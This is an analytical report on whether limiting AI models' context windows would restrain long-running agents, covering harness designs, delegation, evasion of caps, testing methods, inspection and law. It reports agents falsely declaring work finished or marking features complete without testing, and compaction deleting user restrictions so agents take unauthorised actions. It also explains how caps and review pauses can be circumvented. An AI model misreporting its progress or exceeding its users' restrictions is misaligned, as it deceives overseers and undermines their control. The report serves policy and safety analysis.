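A coding agent keeps most of its records in the project's repository, the folder that holds the program and its history. A version control system, usually Git, stores each saved change with a short description and can restore any earlier version. The agent can also add progress notes and use ordinary search commands to find every line in the folder that contains a given word.

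Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* combines these records so that each session can start with an empty window. In the first session, the agent writes a progress log, a list of features (often more than 200) all marked as unfinished, and a script that starts the program and runs basic tests. In each later session, the agent makes some progress and updates the records.

Suppose an agent with a 32K window builds a shared calendar this way, and the harness clears the window between sessions.

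| Window | What it reads first | What the agent does | What it leaves on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | Lists 40 features, builds a basic calendar and writes a test script | The program, the feature list, a progress note and a first saved version |
| 2 | The note, the list and the recent history, then the test results | Adds weekly repeating events and starts on monthly ones | New code, a failing test for events on the 31st and a note about that test |
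| 3 | The same records, then the failing test | Opens the file that handles dates, fixes the fault and reruns the tests | Working monthly events, an updated list and a new saved version |

To catch up, the third session might read 3,000 tokens: 500 of notes, 500 of version history, 1,000 of unfinished features and 1,000 of test results. The calendar's code might have 10,000 lines, or about 100,000 tokens at ten tokens a line. That is three times what the window can hold, but the agent only has to open the file that handles dates.

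The repository holds most of the state because the half-finished program is the most accurate record of the work. A summary can be wrong about what a function does, but the agent can read the function itself or run the tests to see whether it works. That is why the agents in CompAct-Bench could finish most software tasks from the partly finished files alone. The code doesn't show which fixes the agent tried and abandoned, so the agent has to record those in the notes.

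For some models, a fresh window works better than compaction. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared its context limit, even with compaction, and that a fresh window with a written handover prevented this. Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, so Anthropic returned to compaction.

Early in 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used fresh windows on a much larger project. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. They wrote 140 million tokens in all, 700 times what a 200K window holds, but averaged only about 70,000 per session. A script of under a dozen lines kept starting new sessions. Carlini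 spent most of his effort on tests, because an agent with no memory of earlier sessions needs some way to tell what to do next.

### MemGPT and the idea of paging

The idea of giving a language model a managed outside memory goes back to *MemGPT* (2023), by Packer and colleagues, which *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) calls the foundational work. MemGPT borrows from paging, the method computers use to run programs too big for their main memory. The operating system keeps most of the data on disk and moves pieces into memory as the program needs them. MemGPT treats the context window as the main memory and outside databases as the disk.

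The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemGPT's three levels of storage. The context window holds the instructions, recent messages and any records the model is using. A searchable database keeps every past message, and an archive holds documents and long-term knowledge. The model moves text between them by calling functions, for example to search the archive or add a fact to the part of memory that stays in the window. Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on documents longer than the window and on long-running conversations.

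Its main weakness is that the model has to know when to search. The survey uses the term "memory blindness" for cases where a fact is in storage but nothing in the window indicates that it exists. File names and failing tests help a coding agent work out what to open, but an agent reading 50 papers has fewer such clues, as in the earlier example of the blood samples.

### Recursive Language Models

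*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a harness that keeps even the user's input out of the window. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, a short excerpt and instructions for reaching the rest. The model writes code to search or split the text, and the harness runs the code and returns a shortened version of the printed output.

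The code can also call another copy of the model on any piece of the text and store the answer in a variable. With a short loop, the main model could send each of 1,000 documents to a fresh window without any of the documents entering its own. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the window.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. The table compares this setup with giving GPT-5 the whole input directly, up to its 272,000-token limit. Costs are averages per question.

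| Test | Input length in tokens | Direct call | Recursive model | Cost, direct | Cost, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about programs | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 62.0 | $0.13 | $0.11 |
| Research in 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 91.3 | none | $0.99 |
| OOLONG (totals over a whole text) | 131,000 | 44.0 | 56.0 | $0.14 | $0.43 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (comparing all pairs of entries) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 58.0 | $0.16 | $0.33 |

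The direct call scored zero on the document research only because the documents didn't fit in the context window. The two OOLONG tests are fairer because their inputs fit easily. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 failed almost completely when given all 32,000 tokens directly. It did far better when it wrote a program to go through the pairs, and better still, at 76.0, when the copies could call further copies to a depth of three.

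The model can find facts without calling other copies of itself. On the document research task, a version that couldn't make these calls scored 88.0, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 when it had the documents in a file. The calls matter more when the model has to interpret every line, as in OOLONG-Pairs, where the score was 58.0 with them and 43.9 without.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test a smaller window for GPT-5, but the model might need only a small one in their design. If each turn adds at most c tokens to a window of K tokens, the main model gets about K/c turns, and each turn can start any number of calls. A 16,000-token window with 500 tokens per turn allows 32 turns, not counting the tokens used by the instructions.

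The method can also help with reasoning. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of many dependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% by itself and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%.

Commercial agents use a milder form of the same idea. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes agents that write code to run a sequence of tool calls and return only the result that matters, so the intermediate results never enter the window.

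### Subagents and Context-Folding

A subagent is a copy of the model that receives part of a job from a lead agent, works in its own window and sends back a report. It may use tens of thousands of tokens, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's guide, while the lead reads only a condensed result. A subagent can also save its full findings to a file and pass back a reference, so the lead can check details the report left out.

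Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, trained a single model to delegate to itself using two extra tools. One opens a branch, a temporary stretch of work on part of the task. The other closes the branch and replaces its contents in the context with a short message about the outcome. Unlike an ordinary subagent, a branch starts with the main thread in its context, so a long main thread leaves less room for the branch's work.

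The agent ran on Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model, with a 32K-token window and up to ten branches. For comparison, other versions of the agent either stopped when the window filled or replaced their history with a summary up to ten times. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved before and after reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Window | Research, before | Research, after | Software, before | Software, after |
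|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when full | 32K | 28.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Stops when full | 327K | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Summarises | 32K | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Branches | 32K | 42.0 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

After training, the branching agent did at least as well as the one with ten times the context window. It answered 12 more of the 150 research questions correctly. It also solved three more of the 500 software tasks, but that difference is small enough to be effectively a tie.

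Rewarding the final result alone was not enough, so Sun and colleagues also penalised the model for working in the main thread once that thread had filled half the window, and for straying from the task it had set for a branch. The main thread then stayed at about 8,000 tokens while the whole run went past 100,000. The skill also extended to longer jobs. When the researchers combined 50 questions into one, the agent used an average of 32.6 branches, though it had never had more than ten branches in training. Running branches in parallel brought no further gain.

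### How much many small windows can hold

Let B be the space left in a window after the instructions, and r the length of a subagent's report. A lead can read B/r reports, and each subagent can use B tokens, so together the subagents can work through

B × B/r = B²/r tokens.

If each subagent can start subagents of its own, the total rises to B³/r². With a 32,000-token window and 10,000 tokens of instructions, B is 22,000. If each report is 1,000 tokens, one level of subagents can process 484,000 tokens and two levels about 10.6 million, without compaction.

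This capacity shrinks quickly as the window shrinks. With 16,000 tokens and the same instructions, B falls to 6,000, and two levels can process only 216,000 tokens, about a fiftieth as many. A very low cap could therefore restrain a team that communicates only through reports. Shared files remove most of that limit, because the lead can store the reports and reread them as needed.

Shared files can also make a team of agents more effective. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents with no assigned roles a common directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of k agents succeeded as often as 4k agents working separately. The advantage disappeared when the agents had little computation or no clear way to measure progress.

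### A thousand agents on one proof

The largest of these projects is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Dozens of agents had written 13 million lines in 11 days.

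Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform built by a team including members of DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group. It keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. An agent with an empty window can query the graph for pieces that are ready to work on, without knowing how the rest of the proof is going.

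In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform. One agent led 999 helpers, and each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. They shared a Git repository for proofs and plans, and a database in which they claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work. People gave the agents 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the September proof, and told the lead to divide the work among the helpers. They let the agents organise the rest.

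The new proof was a seventh as long, or about 1.9 million lines. At ten tokens a line, that would fill about 19 windows of a million tokens, so no agent could have had all of it in context. The team wrote roughly 2 billion tokens, or 2 million per agent, also more than one such window holds.

Martin and colleagues didn't test a smaller window, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents could have worked under a 32K cap. The task also suits a team of agents unusually well, because mathematicians already knew how to prove the result, the proof divides into thousands of separate statements, and Lean rejects any faulty step before another agent can build on it. Still, in November a newer model with an ordinary database did what had needed specialised software in September, so models are getting better at working through shared storage.

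### Where splitting the work fails

Carlini's agents made quick progress while each could fix a different failing test. But when they tried to compile the core of Linux, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Carlini had to divide the work himself. He compiled most of the files with an existing compiler and only a random selection with the new one, which gave each agent different bugs to fix.

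Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found similar trouble when teams of 10 to 80 agents built a fantasy game. As teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared program, and that share fell steeply for the two oldest models. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by keeping largely to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined many successful changes with real work on shared code, though all the games were bad.

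Another of Anthropic's tests more closely resembles how a cap would split up evidence. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, and the decisive facts were divided among the agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, because the agents didn't share what only they knew or gave way to the majority. Groups using Mythos 5 reached about 85%, so better models may overcome much of this problem. The test was designed to be misleading, but a literature review split between subagents could go wrong in the same way.

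Handovers introduce new errors. According to Anthropic's guide to long-running agents, later sessions sometimes see that much of the work exists and declare the whole project finished, or mark features as complete without testing them properly. False beliefs can also persist. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) recounts how Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing an old Pokémon game, spent many hours looking for tea to give a guard, though only the remake requires it. A fresh window would clear such a mistake unless the agent had written it in its notes. *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) warns that in a team, one agent's error can reach every agent that depends on its output.

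Running many agents is also expensive. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that the number of turns grows as the number of agents raised to the power of 1.724, so doubling a team roughly triples its turns. Teams with a lead agent and direct contact between members needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. Carlini's compiler cost just under $20,000. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the tokens written for the November proof would cost about $80,000, not counting the tokens the agents read. These sums would deter a hobbyist but few companies or governments.

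### What a developer could withhold

A developer can't do much to restrict notes, files and search, because they are ordinary software and a harness can save any text a model produces and put it into a later request. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a bash script and a JSON file are enough to build a working long-running agent in an evening. Subagents need only additional calls to the model. The Python session that Zhang and colleagues used needs a model that can write code. By the earlier theorems, a model that can run programs has no limit in principle on what it can compute.

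The developer could choose not to train the model to delegate. In Context-Folding, branching without any training recovered 13.4 of the 19.2 points lost to the 32K window on research tasks, and 5.6 of the 11.6 lost on software tasks. Training then added 20.0 and 8.8 points, so leaving it out would make a real difference. But anyone with the weights could do similar training. Sun and colleagues needed only 50 steps, and Zhang and colleagues used just 1,000 examples to improve a small model's results as a recursive model by a median of 28%.

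A provider has the most control over the services it runs itself. Claude Code, for instance, now includes memory and other tools for sharing context across sessions. Anthropic could remove these tools, or refuse to host sandboxes and shared databases. This would have little effect on customers who write their own harnesses, but other customers would lose the tools that help a model with a small context window work with long documents.

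Withholding these tools would also harm work that a context cap is meant to leave unaffected. Belcak and colleagues' agents could answer questions about long documents in 16K windows by searching files, and the Fermat proof is the kind of scientific reasoning a developer would want to protect. A provider could go further and offer only a chat page, with no tools and no access for outside software. That would make long-running agents awkward to build, but document analysis and reasoning would suffer without the tools, especially at lower caps.

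## Choosing, testing and keeping a restriction

A developer who still wants to restrain long-running agents needs a narrower restriction than taking tools away from everyone, a fair way to test it, and some reason to think it will last when competitors don't copy it.

### Six designs compared

The table assumes a 32K window wherever a design shortens it. Figures come from the experiments already described, and entries without figures are estimates.

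| Design | Loss to reasoning and documents | Loss to agents | Cheapest way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short window for everything | Cuts off the longest chains of thought, and most long documents no longer fit in a chat | Large if the harness stops at a full window, up to about 9 points if it compacts | A free program that deletes old tool results |
| Long window for single answers, short one when tools are on | Almost none for single answers, some for questions that need a search | The same as for a short window | Running the model's commands without declaring any tools |
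| Cap on total tokens per task | None if the cap exceeds the longest useful answer | Large for as long as the count holds | Starting a new task with notes from the last one |
| No training in compaction | Little, unless the model also misses out on chunked reasoning | About 4 to 8 points on software repair | Another model's summaries |
| No automatic restarts | None for single answers | The agent waits for a person at the end of every window | A script that restarts the agent |
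| Short reinforcement learning episodes | Briefer reasoning, so lower scores on the hardest problems | Less practice at long tasks | Longer training by anyone with the weights |

The restrictions that harm reasoning least are a token cap, a ban on restarts and a context window that depends on tools. Only the provider's servers can enforce these, so the developer of an open-weight model can't use them.

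Customers can evade a context window that shrinks when tools are on, because the provider detects tools only from the list in the customer's request. A harness can leave out the list, ask the model to write its next command as ordinary text, and run whatever it writes. The provider could look for long conversations full of machine output, but that would also catch a programmer who pastes in error messages by hand.

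A cap on total tokens is selective only if it counts repeated reading. If each token counts once, the proof, the 300-page report and the program repair described at the start are all about the same size. If every reading counts, the proof still comes to under 200,000 tokens, while the repair, with its history resent at every call, comes to about 20 million. A cap of one million would leave ample room for the proof and the report but stop the repair after 37 calls, when the agent has read

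37 × 10,000 + 900 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 36) = 969,400 tokens.

Compaction would help this agent much less than it does under a window cap. With an 80,000-token window and three compactions, the agent would still read about 8 million tokens over the whole repair. Even if it kept no history, it would read its 10,000 tokens of instructions 200 times, for a total of 2 million tokens. But an agent searching documents in a 16K window could make at least 60 calls before reaching the cap.

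The agent's user can avoid the cap more easily by ending the task at call 37, saving a note and starting a new task. The cap therefore depends on someone deciding where one task ends. Osogami rejected limits on computation because of the same difficulty.

### Controls that products already have

Developers already offer many of these controls, mostly to help customers limit their bills. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes two for people who build agents on Claude Code's software, a limit on rounds of tool calls and a limit on spending. The first is close to Osogami's proposed limit on consecutive actions, since it doesn't depend on the length of the model's reasoning. Neither limit is set by default, and a customer whose agent reaches one can resume the session with a higher limit and the full context restored.

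Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for everything an agent does in response to one message. The model sees a countdown and should wrap up as the allowance runs out, but it can overrun. The budget counts each token once, so the proof and the repair would count alike. Compaction on Anthropic's servers doesn't reset the count. If the customer's own software does the compacting, Anthropic relies on the customer to report what the agent has already used. A new message, even one as short as "Continue.", starts a fresh allowance, although any earlier history still in the context counts against it.

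*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates a stricter control for agents that run on Anthropic's servers. The customer sets a maximum cost when the session starts, and spending by subagents counts towards it. The session pauses when it reaches the limit, with its files and conversation intact. Avilla set a ten-cent limit for a market research agent, which paused after 11 tool calls. It had spent 12 cents by then because the system checks the total only between requests. When Avilla raised the limit to $5, the agent resumed and finished at $1.83.

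A pause like that is a convenient point for human review. But the customer chooses whether to have one, and Avilla also suggests letting a supervising program decide whether to raise the limit, in which case no person has to review anything.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has settings for the size of the context window and the length at which it compacts the context. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists subagents as on by default, with up to six open at once, and memory across sessions as off. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample settings file in Chinese, also includes a token budget for a whole run, which is still under development. The budget weights the tokens a model reads separately from those it writes. If the tokens it reads include re-sent history, the budget could become the selective kind of token cap.

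Compaction is usually on by default. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes agent software that compacts at 90% of the context window unless this is disabled for a given agent. Amazon Web Services' *Compaction* describes an option, off by default, to pause after each summary. A customer could use it to require a person's approval before every restart.

Removing these features would not remove compaction, because customers can still run their own summariser in their own code, one of three methods that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes. Spending limits have a similar gap. Docker starts a new budget with each session, and restarting its server resets the count even when the old conversation resumes.

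Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that settings deployed by an administrator override a user's own, so an organisation can enforce limits on its own staff. But the organisation can also choose to set no limit. To restrain unwilling customers, a provider would have to impose these controls on them and recognise when two sessions belong to the same job.

### A test procedure

How selective a restriction is varies between models, so a developer has to measure it for each one.

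1. Choose reasoning, document and agent tasks that the unrestricted model completes at similar rates.
2. Run every task at several window sizes, such as 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K, 128K and the full window, and keep the total number of tokens allowed the same.
3. Give the agent the best compaction, storage and subagents available, and count its best result at each size.
4. Compare the losses.
5. Have a separate team try to restore the lost ability with a modest amount of training, then run the tasks again.

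The first step matters because a score near the top or bottom of its range moves less than one in the middle. If the model solves 98% of the reasoning tasks and 50% of the agent tasks, a cap that weakens both abilities equally will mainly lower the agent score, and so will look selective. The reasoning and agent tasks should also cover related subjects, such as proving a theorem and building software to check it.

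Some of the agent tasks must be long enough to fill the unrestricted window several times. Otherwise a small drop in score shows only that the tasks were short, which is the main weakness of the evidence so far. The test also needs many tasks. With 200 tasks and one attempt at each, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and reducing that to two points takes roughly 2,000 tasks. Using the same tasks at every window size helps because some of the luck cancels out.

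Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. In NVIDIA's study, changing the harness more than doubled one model's score with the same context window. Inspect, the testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can compact an agent's context automatically or use the provider's own compaction, and it can warn the agent to save its work to memory first. Testers therefore don't need to build these features from scratch.

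The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for the companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods that bring out the most a model can do. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), those methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. Examples include scaffolding, tools, extra computation and fine-tuning. Testing a context cap with a harness that stops when the window is full would fall well short of that standard.

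For step 4, take R and A from the start, the shares of its full-window score that the capped model keeps on the wanted work and on agent tasks. One way to express selectivity is then

selectivity = (1 − A) / (1 − R).

A value of 1 means the cap hurts both equally. The ratio becomes unstable when R is very close to 1, so a tester should report both losses along with the ratio.

### A worked example

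The scores below are invented to show the calculation. R is the average of the shares for reasoning and documents. Each agent task takes people about 12 hours.

| Test | Reasoning | Documents | Agents | Loss of wanted work | Loss to agents | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full window | 60% | 60% | 50% | | | |
| 32K, no compaction or storage | 54% | 45% | 15% | 17.5% | 70% | 4.0 |
| 32K, best compaction and storage | 57% | 54% | 44% | 7.5% | 12% | 1.6 |
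| 32K, after restoration training | 59% | 57% | 48% | 3.3% | 4% | 1.2 |

In the second row, reasoning keeps 54/60 = 0.90 of its score and documents keep 45/60 = 0.75, so R is 0.825. Agents keep 15/50 = 0.30, so the selectivity is 0.70/0.175 = 4.0. On that figure alone, the cap appears to do four times as much damage to agents as to the work worth keeping.

Most of that advantage disappears in the third row, where the agent can summarise its history and use files. With β = 1, METR's formula converts a 15% success rate on 12-hour tasks to a time horizon of about 2 hours, and a 44% rate to about 9.4 hours. The developer would have announced a time horizon of about 2 hours for an agent that any competent customer could extend to about 9 hours.

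Even the third row flatters the cap, because it assumes that everyone gets the same help. People who build agents will use good compaction. Someone who pastes a contract into a chat probably won't. If ordinary users lose the 17.5% in the second row and agent builders lose the 12% in the third, the selectivity is

0.12 / 0.175 = 0.69,

and the cap does more harm to the work it was supposed to spare. A developer should calculate this mixed figure as well, since it is probably nearer to what would happen after release.

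The last row depends on how much the restoring team can spend. The earlier experiments suggest a starting budget of about $10,000 for models of similar size, and the largest models would need more. If the weights are private and customers can't fine-tune the model, the last row describes what would happen after a theft or leak, and the third row is the better guide to ordinary use.

The tester should also count how often the agent breaks users' restrictions with and without the cap, because compaction sometimes deletes those restrictions. This count doesn't enter the formula, but a cap that shortened tasks by a fifth and doubled the number of unauthorised actions would not be worth keeping.

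### Competition and open models

Customers run into context limits in ordinary products. Fetch Rewards' *Experiment Report* describes an AI shopping assistant that failed on its seventh turn, at about 272,000 tokens. That is an average of 39,000 tokens a turn, so with a 32K window the assistant might not have completed its first turn. The company responded by testing a newer model with a million-token window and built-in compaction.

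Providers encourage longer contexts. Anthropic's *Compaction*, for example, recommends compaction for long-running conversations and agents because it extends the effective context length. A provider that capped context length would be withdrawing something its rivals advertise, and the first customers to leave would probably be those with the longest documents and the most ambitious agents.

Open-weight models set a limit on what one developer can achieve alone. Several already have very long windows, and nobody can recall the copies. Suppose, for illustration, that the best open model is six months behind the capped one and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Its horizon would then be

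1 / 2^(6/3.6) = 0.31

of the capped model's original horizon. If the cap cut the leading agent's horizon by more than about 69%, anyone who wanted a long-running agent would do better with the open model. A stricter cap would drive away customers without shortening the tasks that agents somewhere can finish. An agreement among the leading developers would avoid some of this, but it would have to include companies that release their weights.

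### What an inspector could check

Such an agreement would need some form of inspection, and the designs differ a good deal in how well an outsider could check them. An inspector can easily test a serving cap by sending a request that is too long and seeing whether the provider rejects it. However, this shows only what the inspector's account can do, and the developer's own staff might be using the same model with a million tokens.

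An inspector with access to the weights could measure how well the model predicts and uses text at each context length. Good performance past the limit would prove that the restriction had failed, but poor performance would not prove that it had worked, because fine-tuning might restore the ability. The inspector would have to try fine-tuning the model to find out. Checking what went into training is harder, because the developer would have to hand over records of sequence lengths and data, and the inspector would need a way to confirm that they were complete. A ban on compaction training would be especially hard to enforce, because a developer can teach much the same skill through chunked reasoning on mathematics.

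To check a cap on tokens per task, the inspector would need usage logs that link sessions from the same job. Customers could split a job between accounts or providers, and many would object to anyone looking that closely at their work.

Compaction also makes agents harder to review. When OpenAI compacts a conversation on its servers, the customer gets back an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable", so a reviewer who has to approve the next stretch of work can't read what the agent will carry into it. For restarts to serve as points of review, the provider would also have to supply a readable summary, and the reviewer would need reason to believe that it matched the encrypted item.

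### Context length and autonomy in law

The EU's AI Act mentions context length only as something to disclose. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to tell companies that build on it the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, such as its context window length, but sets no limit on that size.

Autonomy matters more under the EU AI Act, which has a stricter class for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models individually. The criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include a model's level of autonomy and scalability and the tools it can access. *Recital 111* repeats them, and the Commission adds in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

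Providers of models in this class have to assess and reduce the risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of the risks that the Code of Practice requires them always to consider. A developer could argue that a context cap helps reduce that risk. It could also argue that a capped model is less autonomous and so less deserving of designation. A regulator should accept either argument only if the cap still restrains the model when testers use good compaction and fine-tuning. The second argument would make little difference for the largest models, because they meet the compute threshold anyway.

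American law offers no obvious basis for a context cap either. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies based on training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It addresses autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading the control of its developer or user.

### The best case for a cap

The most persuasive case for a cap is that many long-running agents belong to people who use the default settings and never meant to leave them running for a week. If a provider turned off automatic compaction and restarts in its own products, those agents would stop and wait, while anyone who needed a longer run could ask for one. This would be useful even if determined users could get around the cap.

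Such stops also mostly slow long agent tasks rather than short reasoning tasks, and few other restrictions add so much more work as an agent's task gets longer. Suppose a person must spend five minutes reviewing the work each time a window fills. A proof or a question about a report that fits in one window needs no reviews. The program repair with three compactions needs 15 minutes of review. Carlini's compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, so its reviews would take about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work on a project that lasted two weeks.

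Delay has some value too. In the worked example, the cap with good compaction shortened the horizon by about 21%, equivalent to five weeks of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. That is a short delay, but it might help a developer that had just found a serious fault in its monitoring. A serving cap, which the developer could lift after fixing the fault, may make more sense as an emergency measure than as a permanent feature.

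### The best case against it

Nearly all of those benefits come from making the agent stop, which doesn't require a short context window. Limits on turns or spending, with a pause for review, can also stop the agent while leaving it able to read a 300-page report. They also let the provider choose when the review happens, whereas a context window fills at an arbitrary point, which may be halfway through a delicate change.

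Limiting every customer to 32K tokens of context would also give every developer a reason to train agents to work around the limit by summarizing, taking notes and delegating better. Those agents might then hardly depend on the window's length, and changing the cap would have little effect on them.

A cap can also create false confidence. It is a single number that is easy to announce, and a weak test can make it look four times as harmful to agents as to everything else. A company that believed such a result might relax its monitoring or give agents wider permissions, which would leave it less safe than if it had no cap.

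Current evidence favors the case against a permanent, general cap on context length. A provider that wants regular human review would do better to enforce turn or spending limits on the agents it hosts and have a person approve each extension. Customers who run their own harnesses can evade those limits too, by starting new sessions, but the limits barely affect people who use models for reading or mathematics.
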